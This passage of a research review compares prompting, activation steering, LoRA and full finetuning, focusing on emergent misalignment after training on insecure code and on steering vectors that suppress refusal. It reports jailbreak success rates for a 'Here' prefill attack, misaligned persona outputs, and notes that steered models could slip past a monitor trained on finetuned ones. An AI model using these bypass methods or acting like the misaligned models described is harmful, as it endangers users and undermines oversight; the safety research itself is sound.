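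Mishra and colleagues used three models of about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They tested a vector that suppresses refusal on ten harmful requests and an "evil" persona vector on ten ordinary questions. One experiment tried to recover the prompt behind a set of activations. An algorithm called SipIt tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from normal activations. With steered activations it failed at the first token for every prompt and model, because no token's activation came close. When they took the nearest token anyway, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as it would without steering. SipIt only considers prompts of the same length as the original, so this test cannot rule out that a longer prompt would produce the steered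 activations.

In the other experiment, which allowed longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 harmful requests, each with a compliant reply, before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B often stopped refusing. The distance between its activations and the steered ones was smallest with no examples and grew as more were added. If the examples worked in the same way as steering, the distance should have shrunk. In the other models, it grew only slightly.

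This shows that the overall states differ, but it is a poor test of whether steering and the examples share a mechanism, because sixty-four examples change many things about an activation besides willingness to comply. Suppose the original activation is (0, 0), steering moves it to (3, 0), and the examples move it to (3, 5). The examples reproduce the effect of steering exactly along the first coordinate, yet the distance to the steered state rises from 3 to 5. Comparing the activations along the refusal direction alone would be more informative.

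### The same behaviour from a different state

Mishra and colleagues present their results partly as a reply to Bigelow and colleagues, but the two groups study different questions. Bigelow and colleagues predict the probability of an answer, while Mishra and colleagues compare whole internal states, which can differ greatly and still produce the same answer. In one of their smaller tests, Mishra and colleagues told Llama-3.2-1B to copy a steered reply. The model copied it word for word, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones.

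They go too far in one caption of their paper, where they state that no real prompt produces the steered behaviour. Their own experiments include a simple way to produce it, which is to make the model begin its reply with "Here". They tried this on 572 harmful requests and counted the replies that contained no typical refusal phrase.

| Model | No attack | Reply begins with "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
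| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

The scoring is crude, since a reply can avoid every refusal phrase and still be useless to a criminal. But the first three rows show that someone without access to the activations can get much the same result as steering. The model in the last row had received extra safety training against disturbances to its activations, and it resisted the "Here" attack completely but not steering. Someone judging from steering alone would therefore have been right that the first three models were vulnerable to this attack, but wrong about the fourth.

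A successful steering attack is a reason to look for a prompt that has the same effect, and that search has to be done on the same model. The attack is direct evidence of danger only if attackers can alter the model's activations, as they can when they have downloaded its weights. A model that resists every prompt may still be vulnerable to steering. Findings about mechanism are harder to apply to prompting, because steering may put the model in a state that never arises in normal use.

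### AxBench and the ranking of methods

*AxBench* (2025) provides a good check on whether steering's failure to produce a behaviour means that the behaviour is hard to induce. The benchmark uses 500 concepts and tests how well different methods make Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters work a given concept into their answers to unrelated requests. A method could, for instance, make a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge in a recipe. A judge model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with 2, 1 and 2 points scores 3/(½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5. If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero, as it is for an answer that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge".

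| Method | How it induces the concept | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction written by a language model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | A trained low-rank edit to activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA | A trained low-rank change to weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | One trained direction | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| SAE | A direction from a sparse autoencoder, a dictionary learned without labels | 0.165 |
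| SSV | One trained vector, with a different training procedure | 0.026 |

ReFT-r1, the new method introduced with the benchmark, is a form of ReFT limited to a single direction w, which both detects the concept and steers towards it. Each activation h gets a score for how strongly it expresses the concept, equal to the dot product w·h, or zero if that is negative. During training, the method multiplies w by the average of the highest scores in the text and adds the result to the activations. According to Heyman and Vandeputte, the training examples were replies from a prompted model, so ReFT-r1 learned to imitate the effect of prompting.

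Prompting easily made the Gemma-2 models talk about these concepts, and so did ReFT-r1, which steers along one direction just as SSV does. SSV failed because of how it found its direction, but a researcher who had tried only SSV would have concluded that the models can hardly be made to talk about these concepts. Safety researchers risk the same mistake when they use a difference of averages to steer a model towards deception, for example, see little change, and report that the model is hard to steer.

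Later work on sparse autoencoders supports this reading. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) chose features by their effect on the model's output instead of by the text that activates them, and scores nearly tripled. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The features then steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA. This comparison somewhat favors the features, because Jørgensen and Hansen used simpler concepts and chose a separate strength for each feature. Prompting also improved with the simpler concepts and stayed ahead. In their tests, selecting features by their effect on the output helped only modestly, so it is still unclear which part of the selection matters most.

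Better training also narrowed the gap. In July 2025, Wu, one of AxBench's creators, concluded in the blog post *On representation steering* that newer steering methods still lagged behind prompting. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* found that steering vectors trained on preferences between replies did better than those trained only to reproduce text. Steering vectors also kept improving with model size, while prompting stopped improving on the larger Gemma model. In November 2026, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* reported that a trained "shift adapter" came close to a rank-8 LoRA on all 500 concepts.

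*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) presents FLAS, the first learned steering method to beat prompting consistently on the benchmark. It scored 1.015 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.113 on the larger one. FLAS moves an activation in several small steps and recalculates the direction at each one. The paths it learned were curved and varied from token to token, whereas an ordinary steering vector applies a single straight push.

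But AxBench measures few side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on a wider set of measures, including knowledge, mathematics, bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Some steering methods again expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but all of those had more side effects overall. A method by Heyman and Vandeputte that adjusts its strength at each token raised the smaller model's concept score by 1.31 points, compared with 0.96 for prompting, but it also reduced the relevance of the answers by 0.48 points, compared with 0.11 for prompting. FLAS raised the concept score by 1.06 points on English requests but by only 0.47 in four other languages, where prompting worked as well as it did in English.

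SSV did much better in this study than in AxBench. With newly generated training data, it raised the smaller model's concept score by 0.71 points and its overall score by at least 0.1. So a method's poor result may depend on its setup.

The ranking may also change with the behaviour. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting has an advantage on AxBench because developers train chat models to follow instructions, and few of the benchmark's concepts are ones a model would refuse to discuss. Wu reports that a trained steering method for keeping a model from mentioning something still worked under jailbreaks that got around an instruction in the prompt. Prompting can also be the weaker method for behaviour that safety training suppresses, as it was for the Llama model that resisted "Here" but not steering.

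## Emergent misalignment under LoRA and full finetuning

LoRA and full finetuning resemble each other more than prompting and steering do, because both train a model's weights, often on the same examples. Researchers who use LoRA therefore tend to describe their results as findings about finetuning. But the choice of method can greatly affect emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can appear after finetuning on a narrow set of harmful examples.

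### Insecure code and the reliance on LoRA

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 fixed in advance.

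In two control experiments, finetuning on secure code had no such effect, and the effect largely disappeared when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for educational purposes. So insecure code alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause the effect. What the examples imply about the assistant that wrote them probably matters too.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and got more misalignment from wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers also found directions in the activations that correspond to misaligned characters. One of these, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Later studies often use a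 simpler persona direction, the difference between a model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers.

Outside the companies that own the largest models, most of this research uses LoRA. Betley and colleagues used a rank-32 adapter for their own replication on an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained LoRA adapters on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) used adapters of rank 1 and 32. The main reason is that LoRA needs less hardware. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, needed eight H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each to finetune all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model, but only one GPU for LoRA.

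If LoRA results describe finetuning in general, full finetuning on the same examples should produce about as much misalignment. Edward Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that full finetuning can cause emergent misalignment in models of up to 14 billion parameters. But they trained on openly harmful text such as bad medical advice, so their experiments differed from the original experiment in both training method and data.

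### The same data with both methods

Drake and Eberstadt kept the original insecure-code data and varied the finetuning method. They finetuned both the base Qwen2.5-32B, which has only been pretrained, and the instruct version, which has also been trained to follow instructions. Every run used 6,000 examples, the same plain-text format and 750 training steps. For LoRA, they used a variant that scales the update to suit high ranks, with rank 32 on all linear layers. As a control, they repeated each run with secure code written for the same requests.

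They then sampled 100 answers to each of Betley and colleagues' eight questions, none of which mentions code. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The judge agreed with GPT-4o on 97.8% of 678 answers and with a human rater on 88% of 200. These are the rates over four runs with different random seeds, or 3,200 answers per entry:

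| Model and method | After insecure code | After secure code |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct, LoRA | 3.41% | 0.09% |
| Instruct, full finetuning | 0.34% | 0.19% |
| Base, LoRA | 1.84% | 0.44% |
| Base, full finetuning | 0.06% | 0.09% |

For the instruct model, insecure code raised the rate by 3.31 percentage points under LoRA (95% interval 0.84 to 6.28) and by 0.16 points under full finetuning (−0.06 to 0.47). For this model and dataset, the LoRA result is therefore a large overestimate of the misalignment that full finetuning causes.

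The LoRA runs varied widely around their average. The four runs of the instruct model gave 5.12%, 5.50%, 2.88% and 0.12%, and the last equals its secure-code control. A fifth run, which Drake and Eberstadt used for most of their later experiments, gave 4.75%. A researcher who had trained only one adapter could therefore have missed the effect. None of the five full finetuning runs exceeded 0.75%.

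The two methods also differed in learning rate (which sets how far each training step moves the weights), software and hardware, so Drake and Eberstadt ran further controls. When they trained a LoRA adapter with the same script and learning rate as full finetuning, the instruct model gave 3.50% misaligned answers, compared with 0.12% after full finetuning. They also tried four other recipes for full finetuning, and the highest rate was 7 misaligned answers out of 800, compared with 1 out of 800 for secure code, which is probably a real but small effect.

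A more serious complication is that the fully finetuned model mostly answered in code, which gave it little opportunity to express misalignment. In the main recipe, 702 of 800 answers to ordinary questions were code, and only 87 were coherent prose. The recipe with 7 misaligned answers allows a fairer comparison because it produced 429 coherent prose answers. Of those, 1.6% were misaligned, compared with 6.1% for LoRA at the same learning rate. By this measure the difference is about fourfold rather than tenfold, and it comes from a single run of each method.

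Drake and Eberstadt also asked a fully finetuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to reason step by step, which makes a model write more prose. The share of prose answers rose to about 90%, and at most 1.8% of the coherent ones were misaligned.

The eight questions may still miss misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave fewer than 0.4% misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate was 25.0% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string. A fully finetuned Qwen model might also misbehave mainly when a prompt resembles its training data. Repeating Drake and Eberstadt's comparison with that system prompt would test this with little extra work.

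### Rank and learning rate

If LoRA's small number of trainable parameters causes the misalignment, raising the rank should reduce it. Drake and Eberstadt trained the instruct model once at each of four ranks.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The rate falls steadily in both columns, so the increase in code answers at higher ranks doesn't explain the fall. (The rank-32 figure comes from rejudging the answers that first gave 4.75%.) The models with higher ranks also tended to write insecure code more often, so they seem to have learned the narrow task better while misbehaving less elsewhere.

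But a higher rank also lets an adapter learn faster. To separate the effect of rank from that of learning speed, Drake and Eberstadt varied the learning rate. They had predicted that rank 1 would produce more misalignment than rank 64 at every learning rate.

| Learning rate | Rank 1 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0% | 5.1% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10.4% | 1.3% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.8% | 0.6% |

The prediction failed at the lowest learning rate, where the rank-1 adapter hadn't learned to write code at all. Misalignment seems to appear once an adapter starts to learn the task and to decline as it learns more, so Drake and Eberstadt attribute the pattern to rank and learning rate together. LoRA therefore can't be treated as a single condition. The rank-64 adapter at the highest learning rate gave 0.6% misaligned answers, which is within the range of the full finetuning recipes.

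Full finetuning doesn't belong neatly at the end of this sequence as the method that trains furthest, because it fitted the training examples slightly less well than LoRA run through the same software. Its training loss, the error on those examples, ended at 0.20 to 0.22, compared with 0.16 to 0.17 for LoRA, yet it produced almost no misalignment.

The rank effect has appeared in only one size of model. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment stayed at about 2% or less at every rank. Insecure code also causes little misalignment in many other open models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites a study that found no misalignment from it in Qwen3-32B. In Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, insecure code led to 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers and the educational version to 4.5 to 8.0%, the reverse of the original result. We can't learn much from comparing methods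 in a model where neither has a clear effect.

### The direction of the weight changes

Drake and Eberstadt next examined whether the two methods change the weights in different directions. They took the persona direction p, scaled to length 1, and measured how much of each weight change ΔW writes along it. They divided this by the amount expected for a random direction:

enrichment = ‖pᵀΔW‖² / (‖ΔW‖²/d),

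where d is the width of the residual stream and ‖ΔW‖² is the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. For example, if d = 4 and the squared entries add up to 8, a random direction would get 2 on average. If the persona direction gets 6, the enrichment is 3.

| Instruct model | Insecure code | Secure code |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 3.68 | 1.71 |
| Full finetuning | 1.43 | 1.45 |

Only LoRA on insecure code stands out, and the base model shows the same pattern. This suggests that LoRA uses the persona direction and full finetuning doesn't. However, with 5,120 dimensions, 3.68 times chance is only about 0.07% of the squared size of the update. Nearly all of the change lies in other directions, so it is misleading for Drake and Eberstadt to call the update "strongly concentrated" on the persona direction.

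The choice of direction may also have favoured LoRA. Drake and Eberstadt estimated p from the answers of LoRA-trained models, because full finetuning on insecure code produced too few misaligned answers. They expected to see the same enrichment with a second persona vector, built from the original instruct model without any emergent misalignment data. It didn't appear, and every value was between 1.04 and 1.49.

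They also measured the cosine similarity between p and the average change that finetuning caused in the model's activations on a fixed set of texts. On the answers they had used to estimate p, LoRA moved the instruct model's activations towards the persona and full finetuning moved them away from it. On 200 answers that the original instruct model had given to other questions, both methods moved them away.

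| Instruct model, insecure code | Texts used to estimate p | Independent texts |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | −0.03 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Full finetuning | −0.10 | −0.21 |

The ordering of the two methods is the same on both sets of texts, but the sign is not, so LoRA does not always move the instruct model towards the persona. In the base model, the two methods had opposite signs on both sets. Averaged over four runs, full finetuning on secure code also moved the instruct model away from the persona, by nearly the same amount as full finetuning on insecure code, so that movement seems to come from the method and not from anything specific to insecure code.

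### Openly harmful advice

Full finetuning can still cause a great deal of misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the same models on about 7,000 answers containing bad medical advice, LoRA produced misalignment rates of 28.5% in the base model and 25.1% in the instruct model, and full finetuning produced 21.3% and 22.1%. Good medical advice led to rates of 1% or less with either method. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference between good and bad advice is far too large to be due to sampling chance.

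The assumption that LoRA results describe finetuning in general holds fairly well for bad medical advice but fails for insecure code, even with the same model and judge. A dataset that causes misalignment under LoRA doesn't necessarily do so under full finetuning, and full finetuning isn't necessarily nearly harmless on other data just because it is on insecure code.

### Recruiting a persona or building a narrow skill

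In Drake and Eberstadt's explanation, the model already contains a misaligned persona that is somewhat useful for writing insecure code. A low-rank update has little capacity to build a separate skill, so training uses the persona (they call this "recruiting" it), which then affects answers on every subject. Full finetuning has enough capacity to build a narrow skill for insecure code, so it doesn't need the persona. They think bad medical advice, by contrast, is already close to general misalignment inside the model, so learning it produces general misalignment with either method.

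There is good evidence that something like the persona exists before finetuning. In the base Qwen2.5-32B, the persona direction already ranked a random pair of answers, one misaligned and one aligned, correctly about 89% of the time. Nadaf found related structure in Qwen2.5-14B by having the model read identical answers after a prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or careful. The resulting differences in activations overlapped across four unrelated subjects 657 times as much as random directions would. Drake and Eberstadt also tested the direction's causal role by transplanting it, ablating it and steering along it during training, and the results were more complicated than a single misalignment switch would predict.

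The evidence that LoRA activates the persona because this helps the model learn the task is weaker. Drake and Eberstadt measured how the training loss changes when the activations move slightly towards the persona. Before finetuning, this slope was −0.52 for insecure code, so moving towards the persona made the training examples easier to predict. But it was also −0.37 for secure code, so most of the advantage is unrelated to security flaws. After full finetuning, the slope for insecure code was about −0.004, which is consistent with the persona no longer helping the model predict the examples.

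Drake and Eberstadt tested two other explanations for the low rate under full finetuning. One is that the model adopts the persona early in training and later suppresses it. However, the rate of misaligned answers never exceeded 0.75% at the eight points they tested during training, including after 11 steps, when most answers were still prose. The other is that full finetuning changes the weights too much. When they added a penalty for moving away from the original weights, strong enough to eliminate the insecure code, the rate still reached only 1.12%.

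*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers the rival account that finetuning erodes a model's earlier alignment training. Drake and Eberstadt checked how far each finetuned instruct model had moved back towards the base model. All four had moved in that direction to nearly the same degree (cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.80), whether they were trained on secure or insecure code, and with LoRA or full finetuning. This general erosion can't explain why only one of them became misaligned, although it could still contribute to emergent misalignment in other settings.

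The claim that some data lies "closer" to general misalignment is the least well supported part of the account. Drake and Eberstadt's direct measure of distance barely separated medical advice from code. They rely instead on the loss slope, which they measured in four fully finetuned models.

| Training data | Rated explicitness of harm (0 to 100) | Size of the loss slope | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
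| Insecure code | 38 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48 | 0.150 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Extreme sports advice | 66 | 0.106 | 6.4% |

The slopes rank the four datasets correctly, unlike the explicitness ratings. However, a random ordering of four items would be correct one time in 24, and Drake and Eberstadt measured the slopes after finetuning, when a developer could already test the model's answers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, bad medical advice caused about 24% misalignment with a slope of only 0.013. Slopes from models of different widths aren't strictly comparable, but this result doesn't support using the slope as a predictor.

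They also count misalignment from bad medical advice under LoRA as a successful prediction. This adds little evidence, because Turner and colleagues had already released misaligned LoRA models trained on the same data. A better test would be to find a new dataset whose harm is hidden, as it is in insecure code, and predict the results of both LoRA and full finetuning before training.

GPT-4o may be a counterexample. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's finetuning service as changing all the weights, and reports that insecure code reduced the alignment of both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Drake and Eberstadt treat OpenAI's method as unreported. They suggest that if it is full finetuning, insecure code may be closer to general misalignment in GPT-4o than in Qwen. That is possible, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure this closeness, and the explanation is hard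 to refute if closeness can be assumed to differ for each new model. The result for Qwen2.5-32B is therefore much better established than the explanation for it.

### Intruder dimensions and equal accuracy

Researchers had found differences between the two methods well before anyone compared them on emergent misalignment. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the weights using the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum

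W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the component of the input along a direction vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and outputs the result along uᵢ. The terms with the largest singular values have the most influence. Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for what they called intruder dimensions, which are influential directions uᵢ in the finetuned matrix whose cosine similarity to every original direction is below a threshold. Such directions can exist even though the original directions span the whole space, because in 4,096 dimensions a vector spread evenly over all the original directions has a similarity of only 1/64 to each.

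LoRA produced many intruder dimensions in LLaMA2-7B, at ranks up to at least 256, while full finetuning produced almost none. In a model finetuned on mathematics, the intruder dimensions disappeared at rank 2,048, where LoRA is no longer very restrictive. Larger learning rates produced more of them.

Intruder dimensions affect behaviour outside the training task. LoRA usually makes a model forget less of its earlier abilities than full finetuning, but Shuttleworth and colleagues found that intruder dimensions cause much of the forgetting that does occur. In one mathematics model, they reduced the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its size. Accuracy on the task fell by 0.1%, while the forgetting caused by finetuning fell by a third. When they trained a smaller model on six tasks in succession, the intruder dimensions accumulated, and the model forgot more with LoRA than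 with full finetuning.

The misaligned persona is a direction that the model's activations already use, so it is a different kind of thing from an intruder dimension, which is new to a particular weight matrix. LoRA could in principle add a new term to a matrix, and that term could write along an old direction in the residual stream. Testing this would require checking whether the intruder dimensions in a misaligned LoRA model write along the persona direction.

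Some apparent differences between LoRA and full finetuning come from poor tuning. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained a 400-million-parameter encoder, a model that reads text without generating it, to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. At conventional learning rates, full finetuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%, averaged over 15 runs each. They then chose the best of six learning rates for each method using separate validation data and repeated the comparison. This time LoRA scored 84.4% and full finetuning 84.1%. The 90% interval for the difference, −0.75 to 0.00 percentage points, was well inside the 2-point margin they had set in advance for calling the methods equivalent.

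This doesn't happen everywhere. *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026), a study of vision models, also gave each method its own best learning rate, and full finetuning stayed ahead even when LoRA had more trainable parameters. Alderete and colleagues didn't tune the rates for their text-generating model. Full finetuning led there by 2 to 3 points on two of the three versions of the task.

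Alderete and colleagues' result is a good reason to try more learning rates in the insecure-code comparison. In their search, LoRA's best rate was ten times that of full finetuning, whereas Drake and Eberstadt's main LoRA rate was half their full finetuning rate. Since a higher rate reduced misalignment at rank 64, LoRA tuned for the coding task might cause less misalignment than the headline figure of 3.41%. But the two methods could reach equal accuracy on the training task and still differ in emergent misalignment, which shows up in answers to questions far from the training data. Alderete and colleagues established equivalence only on prompts from the dataset they trained on.

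## Emergent misalignment under steering, at inference and during training

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by finetuning models. Ordinary steering only adds the same vector to every activation, so it isn't obvious that a vector made for one narrow task would also make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. If it does, developers who release steered models need to test them for broad misalignment, just as those who release finetuned models do.

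Researchers have found directions that raise or lower misalignment when they steer a finished model. Some also use these directions during finetuning to control what the model learns, which assumes that directions found in a finished model are relevant to training.

### Vectors optimized on one example

The most direct test used steering without finetuning. In the forum post *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* (2025), Jacob Dunefsky used gradient descent to find four vectors that make Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct continue an ordinary web-server program with harmful code. He optimized each vector on a single example with a different harmful continuation, then asked the steered model Betley and colleagues' eight questions. It was far more likely to give misaligned answers than the unsteered model. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, for instance, it mentioned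 surveillance in 2 to 27 of 100 answers, depending on the vector, while the unsteered model never did. Dunefsky and Arman Cohan also reported in a 2025 paper that vectors that make a model write vulnerable code cause harmful answers to unrelated questions.

The harmful-code vectors often made the model refuse to answer, so Dunefsky added a second vector that suppresses refusal. The second vector alone caused much less misalignment, so it can't explain the result. A more important limitation is that the code was openly malicious. When the code's flaws were less obvious, he saw no sign of broad misalignment. His examples therefore resemble bad medical advice more than Betley and colleagues' insecure code, and the experiment doesn't show that steering reproduces their original finding.

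One of the vectors produced general misalignment at moderate steering strengths, but at high strengths the answers turned to code and hacking, the narrow behaviour the vector was optimized for. The four vectors had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.22 to 0.37, far above chance but too low for them to be versions of a single direction.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found that the data used to build a vector also affects how broad the misalignment is. When they calculated each direction only from aligned and misaligned answers about one subject (gender, medicine or money), steering produced narrower misalignment than their general direction did.

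### Weaker refusals

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) present evidence in *The Rogue Scalpel* that seems to conflict with Dunefsky's. They steered models with random vectors and with sparse autoencoder features, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. According to the conference version, even a random direction could raise compliance from 0% to between 1 and 13%, and harmless-looking features were about as bad. In a later study of steering, Cao and colleagues describe the effects as spreading only to a limited extent between domains.

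These results are compatible with Dunefsky's. The random vectors were not optimized to produce harmful behaviour, so the limited spread of their effects is weak evidence about vectors that were. The two studies also measured different behaviours, since complying with a harmful request is a failure to refuse, whereas emergent misalignment originally referred to misaligned answers to innocent questions.

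Steering can weaken refusal even when its purpose has nothing to do with safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised its compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 42%, and to 80% when combined with simple jailbreaks. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), vectors meant to make a model comply more with ordinary requests, or write in a set format, also made it less likely to begin its reply with a refusal and made jailbreaks more successful. Some of this damage may be avoidable. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* reports that removing one direction from a steering vector restored most of the lost safety while keeping the intended effect.

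To see whether such damage extends beyond refusal, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters with five methods and tested them on 17 datasets. They summarize side effects by a figure they call entanglement,

√[(1/n) Σ (score after steering − score before)²],

where the sum runs over the n datasets outside the area they steered. If steering changes two such scores by 3 and 4 points, the entanglement is √(25/2), or about 3.5 points. Steering models to answer harmful requests consistently made them more sycophantic, but its effect on moral judgement and explicit bias ranged from severe in Llama-3.1-8B to negligible in Qwen-2.5-7B. A model can thus lose its refusals without becoming generally worse, so a rise in compliance alone isn't enough to establish broad misalignment.

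### Vectors taken from finetuned models

The largest study of the question is by Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They finetuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code with LoRA, then gave the original and finetuned models the same 6,000 coding requests, without the replies. At each chosen layer, the steering vector is

v = average of (finetuned activation − original activation),

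taken over the tokens of each request and then over all the requests. They added a multiple of v to the original model and tested it on two benchmarks of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, which have 16 categories between them. Steering raised the rate of coherent, harmful answers in all 16. Vectors from models finetuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice also raised it on both benchmarks.

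They repeated the insecure-code experiment on five other models. Each entry gives the rate on StrongREJECT and then on HEx-PHI.

| Model | Original | Finetuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% / 0% | 19.8% / 28.7% | 23.3% / 35.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% / 0% | 13.4% / 26.3% | 19.8% / 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% / 0.3% | 11.5% / 21.7% | 18.2% / 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% / 4.3% | 21.7% / 32.7% | 57.5% / 62.0% |
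| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% / 2.7% | 1.9% / 6.7% | 11.2% / 15.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% / 4.3% | 0.6% / 8.0% | 20.5% / 34.0% |

Cao and colleagues conclude that steering generally causes more severe misalignment than finetuning. That conclusion is too strong, because researchers choose the size of a steering vector. Cao and colleagues multiplied v by more than 1, so steering shifted the original model more, on average, than finetuning had. In one series of runs, the misalignment rate rose from 0.3% at the weakest strength to 37.4%, then fell to zero at the strongest, where only 4 of 313 answers were coherent. Changing which layers were steered moved the rate between 0.3% and 33.6%. A researcher could therefore make steering look either safer or more dangerous than finetuning by choosing the strength and layers.

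The experiment also doesn't independently test whether steering on a narrow task causes broad misalignment. Finetuning had already made the model comply with many kinds of harmful requests, and v is a record of how finetuning changed it. Adding v to the original model tests whether a constant vector can reproduce that change. Dunefsky's vectors are better evidence on whether narrow steering causes broad misalignment because they were made without a finetuned model.

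The vector v does not reliably reproduce the effects of finetuning. In Gemma and Llama, finetuning on insecure code slightly lowered the rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT, but the vectors from the finetuned models raised it to 11.2% and 20.5%. In a control with secure code, the finetuned Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers 9.9% and 15.0% of the time on the two benchmarks, but its vector produced none. This control shows that not every finetuning vector breaks the model's safeguards. However, Cao and colleagues did not rescale the secure and insecure vectors to equal length, so part of the difference could come from their size.

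Models finetuned on insecure code also often inserted irrelevant programming content in their answers, while the steered models generally did so less often. A monitor trained to recognize misaligned finetuned models by this content would probably miss many of the steered ones.

In a smaller experiment, *Emergent misalignment on a budget* took vectors from LoRA adapters that each changed a single layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. These vectors only partly reproduced the misalignment, whereas Cao and colleagues' vectors exceeded it. It therefore seems well established that steering can weaken safeguards across many subjects, but we can infer little about the finetuned model a vector came from by measuring how much the vector weakens them.

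### Controlling misalignment at inference

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. According to *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), the researcher prompts a model to answer questions in character, for example as an evil assistant, and then to show the opposite trait. Another model filters out answers that don't fit. The persona vector at each layer is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of answers. Adding the vector at inference strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

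For most of their experiments, Drake and Eberstadt instead estimated the persona direction from the misaligned and aligned answers of finetuned models. To test whether misalignment depends on such a direction, they ablated it in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had fully finetuned on bad medical advice, using the direction estimated from that model's own answers. The share of misaligned answers fell from about 21% to 10%, while ablating a random direction left it near 22%. Ablating the persona direction at every layer reduced the share to 3.1% but also damaged coherence. The corresponding direction for insecure code didn't work as a substitute, so a developer can't assume that one persona direction will repair every misaligned model.

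They also tested whether a direction could cause misalignment in a model without the harmful training. They took directions from models finetuned on insecure code and added them to models that shared only their pretraining with the source models. The transplanted directions produced 2.83% misaligned answers, averaged over three training seeds, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. A fourth seed had produced too few misaligned answers to estimate a direction. The effect also appeared on 20 questions not used to make the direction. On these, the base model gave 6.3% misaligned answers with the transplanted direction, compared with 3.4% with a random direction and 3.8% without steering.

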